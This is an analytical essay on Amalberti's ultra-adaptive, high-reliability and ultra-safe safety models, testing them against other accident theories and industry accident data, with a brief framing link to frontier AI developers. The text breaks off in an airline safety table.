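# Incremental safety improvement and changes of safety model in high-hazard industries and at frontier AI developers

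## What is a safety model, and what counts as changing it?

Dangerous industries differ both in how safe they are and in how they pursue safety. Deep-sea fishing and civil aviation take nearly opposite approaches. A trawler skipper will seek out the riskiest conditions because they let him land the most profitable fish at the best time, and he relies on his own skill to bring the boat home. Aviation avoids exposing pilots to such risks. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, the authorities immediately grounded aircraft across Europe rather than rely on pilots to cope with the ash. Skippers do want better safety equipment, including an anti-collision system that works in high seas and poor visibility, but so that they can keep trawling in those conditions.

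René Amalberti (2013), in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, drew this contrast to support a larger argument. Amalberti is a French physician and human-factors researcher who studied fighter pilots and fishing skippers and later directed the Foundation for an Industrial Safety Culture in Toulouse. He argues that an industry can become about ten times safer while keeping its usual way of managing risk. To do much better than that, the entire industry has to switch to a different way, and it will do so only after a shock that affects all of it. Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Safer Healthcare*, applied the argument to hospitals and hedged it in several places.

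If the argument is right, it should also hold for frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

A high-hazard industry is one in which failures during normal work can kill people or do widespread damage. Typical examples are nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, chemicals processing, aviation, railways, construction and healthcare, all covered by the book series that includes *Safety Cultures, Safety Models* (2018), edited by Gilbert, Journé and colleagues.

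The term "safety model" is used less consistently. In the opening chapter of that same book, representatives of four large French companies say they find it hard to choose from a "safety cloud" of models and tools. Some of those models describe how accidents happen. The best known is James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an error becomes an accident when it passes through the holes in several layers of defence. Amalberti uses the term more broadly to mean the overall way an industry manages risk, including who creates safety, how far rules fix the work in advance, and who oversees it.

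A safety case is much narrower than a safety model. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operator uses to show that an activity is acceptably safe before it goes ahead. An industry could adopt safety cases without changing its safety model, for instance if nobody outside the operator had the power to reject one.

Incremental improvement is a safety gain that an industry makes while its safety model, in Amalberti's sense, stays the same. A changeover is a whole sector's lasting switch from one safety model to another.

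### Amalberti's three models

Amalberti starts from three things people can do when they meet a hazard. They can refuse the job or wait for better conditions (plan A), do it under good conditions by the recommended procedure (plan B), or go ahead and improvise in conditions that no procedure quite covers (plan C). Every trade does some of each. He puts civil aviation at 40 per cent plan A, 55 per cent plan B and 2 to 5 per cent plan C, and medicine at 5 to 10 per cent plan A, 40 per cent plan B and 55 per cent plan C. He gives no source for these percentages, so they are best read as an experienced observer's impression.

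A trade that relies mostly on plan C develops what Vincent and Amalberti call the ultra-adaptive model (Amalberti's 2013 text calls it the resilience model). Safety depends on the skill and judgement of experts who accept risk as part of the work. They work in small groups, typically of two to eight people, whose leaders owe their position more to ability and past success than to rank. The trade has few procedures and a great many accidents. Colleagues tend to attribute an accident to the victim's lack of skill, so they change little about how they work.

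In the high-reliability model, safety depends on trained teams that apply procedures, watch for trouble and adapt together. The name comes from studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants that ran very hazardous operations with few failures. Team members may depart from a procedure only if doing so makes sense to the group and everyone hears about it.

The ultra-safe model does not need exceptional people at the front line. It relies on standardisation, outside supervision and keeping staff away from risky conditions. Supervisors limit the problems an operator can face to a finite list of breakdowns, each with its own procedure, and train operators until they are interchangeable within their roles. These roles still demand a lot of skill, but in carrying out practised routines, including the one for an engine fire.

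| | Ultra-adaptive | High-reliability | Ultra-safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical trades | Professional fishing, Himalayan mountaineering, combat flying, international finance, hospital emergencies | Merchant navy, fire service, oil industry, operating theatres | Civil aviation, railways, nuclear power, medical laboratories, radiotherapy |
| Who creates safety | Individual experts | The team, which organises itself and protects its members | Regulators and supervisors, with staff who follow protocols |
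| Training | Shadowing experts, gaining experience, learning one's own limits | Team training in how to adapt procedures to the situation | Team training in how to apply procedures, in emergencies too |
| Use of accidents | Little analysis; people study the stories of those who survived | An inquiry each time, mainly to handle the same situation better next time | Analysis aimed at never meeting the same conditions again |
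| Stated risk level | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Better than 1 in a million |

Amalberti has kept to this scheme. His slides for a talk in Dubrovnik, *Approaches to Safety*, are undated but cite work from 2018. They still sort trades by whether power goes to experts, the group or regulators, and add that ultra-safe training permits no improvisation.

The bottom row of the table needs care because Amalberti places every trade on one scale without saying whether "1 in a million" is per worker, per flight or per something else. His notes use fatal accident rates for fishing fleets, deaths per 100,000 workers for oil and gas, and accidents per million departures for airlines. For aviation and nuclear power, he also cites a safety level that designers guarantee in advance, which is not an accident record. Risk per worker and risk per flight are different quantities,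 so using one scale makes trades look comparable when they may not be.

Taken literally, the numbers put some industries in the wrong column. The best oil and gas operations in Amalberti's notes lose 12 workers in 100,000, or about 1 in 8,000. That falls in the ultra-adaptive band, although he cites the figure to illustrate the high-reliability model. African airlines, at 7.41 accidents per million departures in his source, fall outside the ultra-safe band that civil aviation is supposed to occupy. So a risk figure cannot show which safety model an industry follows, and crossing one of the boundaries does not by itself mean that an industry has changed its model. Evidence of a change has to come from the other rows: who creates safety, what the training is for, and what people do after an accident.

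The sorting of industries into models is also loose in places. Amalberti lists oil exploration under both the ultra-adaptive and the high-reliability model. Vincent and Amalberti separate drilling, which necessarily involves embracing risk, from oil processing, where risk can be kept low, but concede that the distinctions may not be clear cut in practice.

Why not simply move every trade to the right-hand column? Amalberti's answer is a small equation:

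total safety = controlled safety + managed safety

Controlled safety comes from rules, barriers and supervision, while managed safety comes from people on the spot adapting. Nearly all the safety on a trawler is managed, and nearly all the safety in an airliner is controlled. People who never meet a strange situation lose the ability to handle one, so a rule that adds controlled safety also reduces managed safety. In 2013 Amalberti wrote that nobody had found a way to keep both at full strength. His equation is more an illustration than a calculation, since he gives neither term a unit and varies the type size to show which one dominates. But it does explain why he sees each model as a trade-off with its own drawbacks.

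One of those drawbacks is having to refuse work. In his slides for a 2016 talk, *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, Amalberti plots the models by adaptability and safety. He also marks the share of working situations a model has to exclude, with guesses of 1, 5 and 15 per cent, each followed by a question mark. For example, a fishing fleet would catch very little if it stayed in port whenever an airline would have cancelled a flight.

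Amalberti also thinks his own field pays too little attention to less safe industries. He reviewed 2,072 conceptual articles on safety from eight journals over twenty years. Of these, 1,547 dealt with nuclear power, aviation, chemicals, offshore work or construction, and only 42 were original studies of skilled trades with poor safety records, such as mining and fishing. He suggests that researchers who mostly study very safe industries will tend to prescribe what those industries do.

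### Four claims

Amalberti makes four claims about the models, and they carry the whole argument about incremental improvement and changeovers.

**Each model can be improved about tenfold.** As evidence, he finds that the safest operators in a single trade are roughly ten times safer than the least safe, whichever model the trade follows. The risk bands in the table are wider than that (the first two each span a factor of a hundred), so a trade could become ten times safer and still be in the band where it started. The gap between operators also does not by itself show that the whole trade can become ten times safer, because the least safe operators may face harder conditions than the safest. Vincent and Amalberti are more careful than the 2013 text on this point. They say that there *may* be a limit to what an ultra-adaptive trade can achieve without changing its model.

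Amalberti says that adding a feature of one safety model to another usually brings no gain and can do harm. His best example is a pair of Airbus A310 flights by the Romanian airline Tarom in the mid-1990s. One crew, approaching Paris, found the aircraft in an unexpected attitude and only just recovered. The other crew failed to notice their aircraft banking after take-off from Bucharest, and 60 people died. Both inquiries pointed to pilots having too little training in flying by hand. The civil aviation authorities refused to bring that training back because they feared it would encourage the "heroes" whom aviation had worked for years to get rid of. They chose clearer warnings and more automation instead. Amalberti describes aviation as locked into its approach, unable to let improvisation back in even where it might help.

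In the other direction, he thinks strict procedures might reduce deaths in deep-sea fishing or combat flying but would end those professions. He also imagines a nuclear industry that responds to the 2011 Fukushima accident by training a few expert improvisers for every power station. He concludes that this is not feasible, because the industry would need them perhaps three times a century and would have to keep them away from the controls the rest of the time, in case they improvised when nothing was wrong.

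The later book makes this claim harder to defend as stated. Vincent and Amalberti describe a hospital team that works in all three ways in a single afternoon, and a surgical team that is highly reliable on a well-staffed Tuesday morning but has to improvise on a Sunday night. Radiotherapy and blood transfusion follow the ultra-safe model in the same hospitals that perform emergency surgery. In his 2016 slides, Amalberti advises blending strategies to suit the context. These statements are consistent with the 2013 claim only if it is read narrowly, which makes it more plausible but means it rules out much less. On this reading, one organisation can use different models for different tasks or at different times, but it cannot ask the same people, in the same task, both to follow the procedure without exception and to improvise freely.

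A single company, hospital or fleet can improve within its safety model but cannot adopt another one alone. For example, a patient who needs a hip replacement and also has diabetes should wait until the diabetes is under control, since the operation is never urgent. In the United Kingdom, according to Amalberti, the health system controls access to surgery tightly enough to make the patient wait. In France, the patient can visit as many surgeons as he likes, at public expense, until one offers a convenient date. A French surgeon who insists on waiting risks losing the patient to a colleague, so French surgeons take more risks. How much risk they take depends on how the rest of the system treats a surgeon who refuses to operate, and hardly at all on the surgeon's own attitude to safety.

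Vincent and Amalberti, however, give an example of a change that one hospital could presumably make by itself. Many hospitals have the same teams carry out planned and emergency surgery on the same day, and the constant disruption pushes all of the work into an adaptive mode. If each type of surgery had its own team, both teams could work largely in a high-reliability mode. They add that a longer-term change of approach requires adjustment in the wider organisation and possibly in regulation. Still, the example suggests that the boundary of "local" is less firm than the 2013 text implies.

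**A switch of safety model needs a changeover event.** Amalberti uses this term for an event that affects an entire profession and its economy. His example is the European chemical industry, which he says moved permanently to a high-reliability model after the 1976 accident at Seveso, Italy, and the 1982 European directive.

In the 2013 text, a switch *requires* a changeover event, while in the 2016 text it *often only occurs after* one. The later wording allows exceptions, and Vincent and Amalberti may describe some themselves. They write that some kinds of surgery began as high-risk experiments, became manageable as surgeons learned more, and ended as routine. Units that do only cataract or hernia operations now get very consistent results, though careful selection of patients may account for part of that. Vincent and Amalberti mention no shock to the profession in this history. A defender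 of the 2013 claim could correctly reply that a single type of operation is not a sector.

The definition is loose because it does not require the event to be a disaster. In the chemical case, the event could be the accident, the directive six years later, or both together. If any cause of a successful switch counts as a changeover event after the fact, the claim cannot be wrong and gives no information about the next switch. The claim has content only if one can specify beforehand what sort of event would be large enough, and then find events of that size that led to a switch and others that did not.

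### What a lasting switch takes

The two texts name several conditions for a changeover that lasts, and one price that the industry pays for it:

- The event has to reach the whole profession and its economy. An accident that remains one company's misfortune is not enough.
- The working conditions that the outside world imposes have to change. For hospitals this would mean a different way of managing demand, which Vincent and Amalberti call politically unfeasible at present.
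- Regulators and governments usually force the change. In the chemical case "and many others", Vincent and Amalberti write, it did not come from within the industry.
- Front-line staff have to accept the new model, and it has to fit the values of their team and organisation.
- The industry goes through a long adjustment. It gradually loses the flexibility of the old model and gains the safety of the new one.

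Amalberti says that nobody can impose a new safety model against the will of the people who work in the system and against the values they regard as essential, and that those values have to change first. This is a stronger claim than the later book makes. Yet he also says that regulation often imposes the transition. Both claims can be true if outside pressure starts the change and workers' acceptance determines whether it lasts, but neither text says this explicitly or says how long regulators can push before workers have to accept the new model.

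In Amalberti's theory, a changeover event is necessary but not sufficient for a change of safety model, and finance is his example of a shock that was not enough. The crisis that began with sub-prime mortgages affected an entire profession and its economy, and many people wanted banks to adopt something closer to a high-reliability or even an ultra-safe model. According to Amalberti, the proposals that governments discussed at their summits never got past good intentions because the system's purpose is the freedom to make money competitively, and nobody with influence was ready to give that up for a safety gain that would come much later than the sacrifice.

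A changeover must last and cover the whole sector, so some switches between safety models do not count. Fighter pilots fly under something close to an ultra-safe model in peacetime and switch to the ultra-adaptive model when their country sends them to war. Switching causes problems in both directions, as pilots miss opportunities in the first days of fighting and remain in the habit of breaking rules after they return home. But the air force keeps both models ready and moves between them as needed, so the sector has not abandoned either.

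A new rulebook does not show that the safety model has changed either. Healthcare already has far more procedures than any clinician can know, and staff follow them inconsistently. Vincent and Amalberti cite an Australian study in which adult patients received 57 per cent of the care that guidelines recommend, ranging from 13 per cent for alcohol dependence to 90 per cent for coronary artery disease. Outside inspection is also weak evidence of a change when the inspector seldom refuses anyone. According to Amalberti's 2016 slides, France's hospital accreditation from 2010 to 2014 passed 225 of 1,296 hospitals without qualification, gave 1,067 a weaker or provisional verdict, and failed 4.

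## Do theories of accidents agree that safety models are distinct?

None of the other well-known theories of accidents sorts industries into Amalberti's three models. Most offer a single explanation meant to hold for any hazardous organisation. But they imply quite different views of how far an organisation can get by doing its usual things better, and of what has to change after that.

### Perrow: some technologies will fail however well people run them

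Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He looked at two properties of a technology, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means there is little slack. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government website about patient safety, defines a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it has started.

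Small failures happen constantly in any plant. Where the parts interact in complex ways, two or three failures will eventually combine in a way nobody has seen before. Loose coupling gives staff time to work out what is happening, but in a tightly coupled plant the trouble spreads before they understand it, and their response can make it worse. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators believed that the reactor held too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, 2019). By calling such accidents "normal", he meant that they follow from the design of the system, though they can be rare.

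If Perrow is right, the usual remedy of adding alarms and safety devices can backfire, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Better management can't fully solve the problem either. Complexity requires people on the spot who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. His argument is close to Amalberti's claim that safety models do not mix, and predates it by about thirty years.

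Perrow therefore considered a third option besides improving or replacing the way people manage a technology, which was to change the technology itself or give it up. He thought society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and make modest improvements to chemical plants and aviation. Redesign can also move a system out of the dangerous category. Perrow's example was air traffic control, where better organisation and new equipment had reduced complexity and coupling.

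Perrow's categories do not match Amalberti's. The chart in Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* classes nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. Amalberti puts nuclear power and aviation under the ultra-safe model but chemicals under the high-reliability one. He also puts rail transport under the ultra-safe model, though Perrow charts it as tightly coupled but fairly simple. If both are roughly right, the technology does not determine which safety model an industry follows, and an industry could change its model without changing its technology. It would then have fewer accidents but could still have the kind Perrow described. His theory gives no accident rate, so even a tenfold improvement would not contradict it.

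### High-reliability research: some organisations do much better than they should

Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, describes how a research group based at Berkeley started from the same worry. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Paul Schulman concluded from the existing literature that organisations running such demanding technologies were bound to fail sooner or later. Yet some were doing far better than that. The group studied air traffic control, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Three senior researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years, observing and learning jobs in different parts of the ship.

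Their best-known finding is that authority on a carrier's flight deck shifts with the situation. Formal rank governs routine work. When aircraft are landing in quick succession, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, who may be quite junior. For certain emergencies, the crew has a rehearsed plan that assigns everyone a role. By switching between central and local control, the carriers seemed to combine the two, which Perrow had thought impossible. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the research into five habits: worrying constantly about failure, distrusting simple explanations, paying close attention to front-line work, preparing to recover from surprises, and letting the person with the most expertise decide.

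If the five habits are treated as a recipe, they favour improvement, since any hospital or refinery can start practising them. But according to Bourrier, the original researchers picked organisations that already had outstanding records and did not set out to make recommendations. We cannot tell from their studies how much safety the habits produce, because nobody checked how often less successful organisations have the same habits. Rochlin disliked the label "high reliability" and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

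The popular version also kept the internal habits but dropped the Berkeley group's main criterion for a high-reliability organisation, which was that society demanded failure-free operation from it. Bourrier doubts that the health system will ever qualify. Her point fits Amalberti's view that the outside world has to change the conditions of work before a new safety model can last. If a hospital adopts the habits but patients, insurers and politicians demand the same things as before, it has probably improved within its old model.

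Amalberti's classification also conflicts with some of the original research on high reliability. Researchers derived the idea partly from air traffic control and Diablo Canyon, which belong to civil aviation and nuclear power, his standard examples of the *ultra-safe* model. He could reply that he borrows the name "high reliability" for a type of trade, while those researchers were studying teams. That may be right, but then an ultra-safe sector can contain high-reliability teams, which is relevant to whether safety models can be mixed.

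### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He used the history of American nuclear weapons, which looked like a favourable case for the Berkeley group because the military had discipline, money and redundancy, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. He found a long series of close calls in the records. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and signalled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

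Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. The alarms were meant to make the bases safer, but one nearly caused armed aircraft to launch. He also stressed that organisations have interests of their own and tend to describe a near miss as proof that their safety measures worked, so they learn less from it than they could.

His evidence is stronger on how accidents can happen than on how often they do. A close call shows both that dangerous interactions happen and that something stopped them, so each camp can cite it as support. La Porte replied that the theories had never been rivals and that his group's work could count as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow did not accept this, and questioned whether researchers who spent so long with these organisations could stay objective. Bourrier lists several later writers who called the theories complementary. Both theories are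 also narrower in scope than their fame suggests. Perrow did not count the disasters at Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents, and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was not one.

The dispute gives only modest guidance on whether to improve a safety model or replace it. Good organisation can make a dangerous technology much safer than Perrow's theory predicts. But a good safety record does not show that the remaining risk is small, especially when the record is short and a single failure would be catastrophic.

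### Reason's layers and Rasmussen's drift

James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the accident theory that best supports incremental improvement. An investigator finds the holes in the layers of defence, including the "latent" ones that managers created long before the accident, and the organisation closes them or adds another layer.

Amalberti calls Reason a teacher and a friend, and in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management* he makes four objections to the model:

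- It treats an accident as a chain in which one failure leads to the next.
- It breaks work into parts and looks for the defective part, so it misses accidents in which every part did its job.
- It assumes that removing hazards is the way to progress, whereas many enterprises survive by accepting some exposure to them.
- It assumes that more safety is always better for the enterprise. Systems that have become extremely safe also become rigid, and they find their few remaining accidents harder to survive.

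One of Amalberti's examples illustrates the second objection. Some Boeing 737s had a button that held the aircraft at its current altitude. To protect automatic landings in poor visibility, and to meet the regulators' requirements for them, the designers disabled the button during the final approach. A pilot who wanted to hold altitude at that point first had to go through a sequence of disconnections and reconnections. Pilots who did not realise which phase they were in pressed the button, got no response, and reacted badly. According to Amalberti, several accidents and serious incidents followed before the manufacturer corrected the design. The button, the autopilot and the protection all worked as specified. Reason's defenders would probably still call the design a latent hole, but the designers created that hole by adding a layer of protection.

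Only the first two objections count against Reason's explanation of accidents. The third and fourth concern what an enterprise should want, and someone could agree with both and still accept his explanation.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, asked why defences wear away. In a 1997 paper he described work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and loss of control leading to an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures push work towards the accident boundary. This can happen without anyone deciding to be unsafe, because each shortcut seems to work, and where there are several layers of defence, breaking one has no visible effect.

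The official safety plan for North Sea trawlers, for example, gives skippers separate fishing zones and systems that help vessels avoid collisions by broadcasting their positions. But the fish do not stay in the zones, and a skipper who broadcasts his position also shows his competitors where the fish are. Amalberti reports that skippers often fish outside the permitted zones and switch the systems off.

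On Rasmussen's account, any improvement made only by tightening rules will fade while the pressures stay the same. He recommended making the boundary visible to the people near it and letting them practise coping there. His account supports Amalberti's argument in explaining why a new rulebook does not amount to a changeover, since people will drift back to the old way of working if cost and workload still push them there. But Rasmussen explains this without separate safety models. The same pressures act in every industry, so the differences between industries could be a matter of degree, with regulators in aviation perhaps resisting those pressures more strongly than anyone does in fishing.

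### Hollnagel and Leveson: adapt better, or control better?

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, called the traditional approach Safety-I. It defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, and tries to eliminate the causes of failure. Safety-II aims to have as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel observes that people continually adjust their work to circumstances, and that these adjustments account for success as well as failure. He concludes that an organisation should study ordinary work and strengthen its ability to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.

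Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) support part of this in *Variability*. They point out that most knowledge about departures from procedure comes from investigating failures, so nobody knows how often the same departures do no harm. Telling whether a departure is dangerous requires comparing how common it is among people who had an accident and people who did not. They also note that workers can halt an operation by following every rule to the letter, which suggests that normal work depends on sometimes departing from the rules.

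But they reject Safety-II as a replacement. Confidence that people will cope can lead an organisation to neglect prevention. They consider this too risky where a wrong judgement could harm a whole society. They want engineers to design for known hazards and then build people's ability to adapt into the same design. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a critical review of the "New View" of safety, which includes Safety-II, also asks how Safety-I and Safety-II might be reconciled or at least co-exist. If they can, one industry can combine them in different proportions, which makes it hard to treat Safety-I as an old model and Safety-II as its successor.

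Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, every hazardous system has a hierarchy of controllers, from the legislature and the regulator through company managers down to operators and software. Each gives instructions to the level below, receives information back, and acts on its own picture of what is happening. Accidents occur when the hierarchy fails to enforce a safety limit, for instance because a controller's picture is wrong. The Boeing button fits this account well, since the pilots wrongly believed the aircraft was in a state where pressing it would work.

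Leveson agrees with Perrow that accidents can arise from interactions between sound components, but does not think they are inevitable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Leveson call Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic. They also criticize the Berkeley group, arguing among other things that reliability and safety are different properties. The altitude button was perfectly reliable because it did what its specification required every time.

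In *Safety-III*, Leveson contrasts her approach with both Safety-II and high-reliability practice. She says that many industries, especially aviation, already use a systems approach and have greatly reduced their accident rates with it. Her main criticisms of Safety-II are that Hollnagel's Safety-I caricatures what safety engineers do, and that asking front-line staff to adapt leaves a hazardous design in place and puts the burden back on them. The second criticism seems right for hazards that designers can foresee. It is weaker for the surprises that interest Hollnagel, because an engineer cannot write a constraint against an event nobody has imagined.

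Leveson's method mostly removes the choice between improving a safety model and replacing it. An analyst finds the inadequate control and repairs it at whatever level it occurs. Correcting a misleading display is a small repair, while giving a regulator the power to stop an unsafe operation amounts to what Amalberti would call a changeover. No threshold separates the two cases, though the second will meet more resistance.

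It would help to compare industries that adopted these theories with industries that did not, but there may be none that fully adopted them. Jean Pariès, a French safety specialist, says in the closing chapter of *Managing Future Challenges for Safety* (2022) that industry borrowed only pieces of the ideas of Perrow, La Porte, Rasmussen, Leveson and Hollnagel, and kept trying to anticipate every situation and prescribe the response. He considers this a mistake, but concedes that the old approach has brought considerable progress over recent decades.

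### Can an industry mix safety models?

Amalberti's 2013 argument against mixing safety models relies on three cases: manual-flying training in airlines, strict procedures in deep-sea fishing, and expert improvisers in nuclear plants. All three depend on exposure to risk, which ultra-safe industries try to prevent but fishing fleets need to make a living. In a later opinion piece, *Professionals, experts, and super experts*, Amalberti adds that experts are role models for the young but take more risks and have more accidents than the average person.

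The reasoning is plausible, but the cases are weak evidence for it. The airline case shows what regulators feared, the fishing case is a prediction and the nuclear case is a thought experiment. Amalberti gives no accident figures for an industry that tried a mixture and became more dangerous, or failed to become safer.

The airline case has also changed since Amalberti wrote. In November 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a rule that requires airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and extreme attitudes, and European regulators introduced similar requirements later in the decade. This is much of what he said the authorities would not allow. He could answer that the pilots learn a standard recovery technique, so the ultra-safe model has only gained another emergency procedure. That is a fair description of much of the training. But if every successful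 import from another model is counted as a procedure, no example could count against his claim.

Healthcare is harder to reconcile with the view that the models are distinct, because the same people in the hospital team use all three in one afternoon. Vincent and Amalberti add that even a team with highly proceduralised work may have to improvise in unusual circumstances, and that even the most adaptive clinical areas depend on a core of procedures that staff follow closely. Staff therefore keep to some fixed rules while they improvise, which is a mixture of models in the ordinary sense.

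Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zurich whose work Vincent and Amalberti cite for their three approaches, treats stability and flexibility as two demands that most organisations have to meet together, in proportions that depend on how much uncertainty they face and whether they can reduce it. Rules can help with both, because a rule can prescribe an exact action or can leave the action open and specify only the goal or how the team should reach a decision. Teams can also switch between routine and improvisation if their members notice when they need to switch and do it together. If Grote is right, mixing safety models is dangerous mainly when people in the same team disagree about which rules are in force. For example, a surgeon who departs from the protocol creates a hazard if the anaesthetist assumes she is following it, but if she announces the departure, she is acting as Amalberti's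 own high-reliability model requires.

The industries that Amalberti calls ultra-safe also differ in how they work. Bourrier studied five nuclear plants and found that staff made informal adjustments often at some and rarely at others, depending on how each plant organised the work. In the opening chapter of the Laroche and colleagues volume, Corinne Bieder and Jesús Villena-López describe "two worlds" inside advanced high-risk organisations. One is a formal system of rules and accountabilities that lets the company show outsiders it has every risk under control. The other is what managers and operators do to cope with situations the formal system does not cover.

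This pattern could be a successful mixture or a failed one. Amalberti describes how managers of very safe systems add protective procedures after each accident, partly to cover themselves, until the procedures hinder the work and staff start to bypass them. Bieder and Villena-López view the informal practices more favourably, as a response to real uncertainty. Deciding between these readings would require accident data from comparable organisations that differ in how much they rely on procedures and on informal practices.

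The claim that safety models cannot be mixed, at least as Amalberti stated it in 2013, therefore fails for teams. A narrower version holds for whole sectors, for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Some features of a safety model belong to the sector and cannot change from one hour to the next, such as whether the authorities can ground every aircraft in a region, or whether the health system lets a patient whose surgeon advises waiting find another surgeon the next week. A team can move between strict procedure and improvisation during an afternoon, but these features stay the same.

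Even a single sector can use different safety models for different activities, as healthcare does for blood transfusion and emergency surgery. But it cannot coherently give two answers to the question of who may stop the same activity. If a skipper can sail after a regulator forbids the voyage, the regulator has no real power to stop it. This claim is much weaker than Amalberti's original and rests more on logic than on accident statistics, but it helps identify when a sector has changed from one model to another. A lasting change across the sector in who can refuse or halt the work is much stronger evidence of a changeover than changes in front-line teams' behaviour, which are weak evidence because they happen all the time.

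## How far can an industry improve without changing its safety model?

Amalberti claims a tenfold gap in safety between the least safe and the safest operators in a trade. His evidence is in three footnotes to *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, one for each safety model.

| Trade and model | Least safe | Safest | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep-sea fishing (ultra-adaptive) | No rate given | No rate given | 4 among French ship owners, 9 worldwide |
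| Oil and gas extraction (high-reliability) | 130 deaths per 100,000 workers, in some African countries | 12 per 100,000, at the best wells | 10.8 |
| Airlines (ultra-safe) | 7.41 accidents per million departures, in African countries | 0.63 per million, in Western countries | 11.8 |

He rounds all of these to about ten.

The ratios depend heavily on the groups compared. The fishing row compares ship owners, the airline row compares regions, and the oil row compares whole countries with individual wells. *World Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) sorts countries into three groups and gives the risk of dying on a flight in 2008–14 as 1 in 25 million for the richest group and 1 in 1 million for the poorest, a ratio of 25. Chance also widens the gap where operators are small. An owner with three trawlers may go a decade without a death or lose a whole crew in one night, and neither outcome is much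 evidence of the owner's safety standards.

Even if the ratios are right, a whole industry would improve much less than tenfold by copying its best operators. Amalberti gives the world average for oil and gas extraction as 30.5 deaths per 100,000 workers. If every operator matched the best wells, the rate would fall by a factor of 2.5, to 12, and only the worst operators would become ten times safer.

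The main problem is that the spread in accident rates between operators at one moment can't show a limit on how much they can improve over time. Suppose that the least safe airlines have ten times the accident rate of the safest, and that every airline cuts its rate by 7 per cent a year. After fifty years, they will all be about 38 times safer, and the least safe will still have ten times the rate of the safest.

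AFP (2024) reports that deaths per boarding roughly halved in 2018–22 even in the highest-risk countries. According to MIT News, flying in today's higher-risk countries is safer overall than it was in the leading air-travel countries a few decades ago.

The spread in safety among an industry's operators is therefore some evidence that the industry can become safer without changing its safety model, since some operators are already safer than others under that model. It does not support the other half of the tenfold claim, that such improvement is limited to a factor of ten.

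### Where a ceiling could come from

Amalberti had given a better reason to expect a ceiling some years earlier. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, compared industries and asked what each would have to give up to become safer. They define a barrier as a feature that every kind of work at or below some level of safety has, and every safer kind of work lacks. They list five, and Amalberti's 2013 text attaches a best achievable risk to the first three:

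1. Nobody limits output. An emergency doctor has to see every patient who comes in, however tired he is. Such work can't get below a risk of about 1 in 1,000.
2. Professionals pursue their own goals and ignore the effect on others. A surgeon running four hours late may finish his list without a mistake, but his last patient returns at midnight to a ward with too few nurses. The limit here is 1 in 10,000.
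3. Professionals are craftsmen who sell what makes them different. Patients choose a surgeon by name, while passengers never ask who is flying. Amalberti says no skilled trade has done better than 1 in 10,000.
4. In industries that are already safe, people fear blame for the few remaining accidents and add rules that protect themselves at their colleagues' expense.
5. Accidents become so rare that nobody knows which rules prevent them, so the rules pile up.

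On this account, an industry reaches a limit when further safety would require giving up something its members or customers want to keep. It can keep buying better equipment and training, but the risk stays high until it gives that thing up. This at least explains why there would be a limit, which the variation between operators does not.

Amalberti and colleagues give the example of Himalayan mountaineering, where climbers who reach more than three of the 8,000-metre peaks face a risk of death above 1 in 30. This figure has been stable for more than fifty years, although clothing, ropes and weather forecasts improved enormously over that time. Climbers presumably used the improvements to attempt harder climbs.

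The rest of the evidence is weaker. Both the barriers and the factor of ten come mostly from comparing industries at one point in time. Amalberti and colleagues admit that some of their risk figures are local estimates, and they ask readers to rely more on the ranking of industries than on the values. They also say that the chemical industry and road transport adopted aviation's safety tools, made important gains over two decades, and then levelled off well short of aviation. Following industries over time in this way would be the right kind of evidence, but the work they cite for it dates from 1987, eighteen years before their article.

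### The airline record

Airlines have the best long record for testing the claim. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures death risk per boarding, which is the probability that the passenger on a randomly chosen boarding in some period did not survive the flight.

Airline Pilot Central's *New Study Shows Air Travel is the Safest It’s Ever Been* gives Barnett's worldwide figures up to 2017. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* adds those for 2018–22, from a study he wrote with Jan Reig Torra.

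| Period | Death risk per boarding | Times safer than the period before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 |
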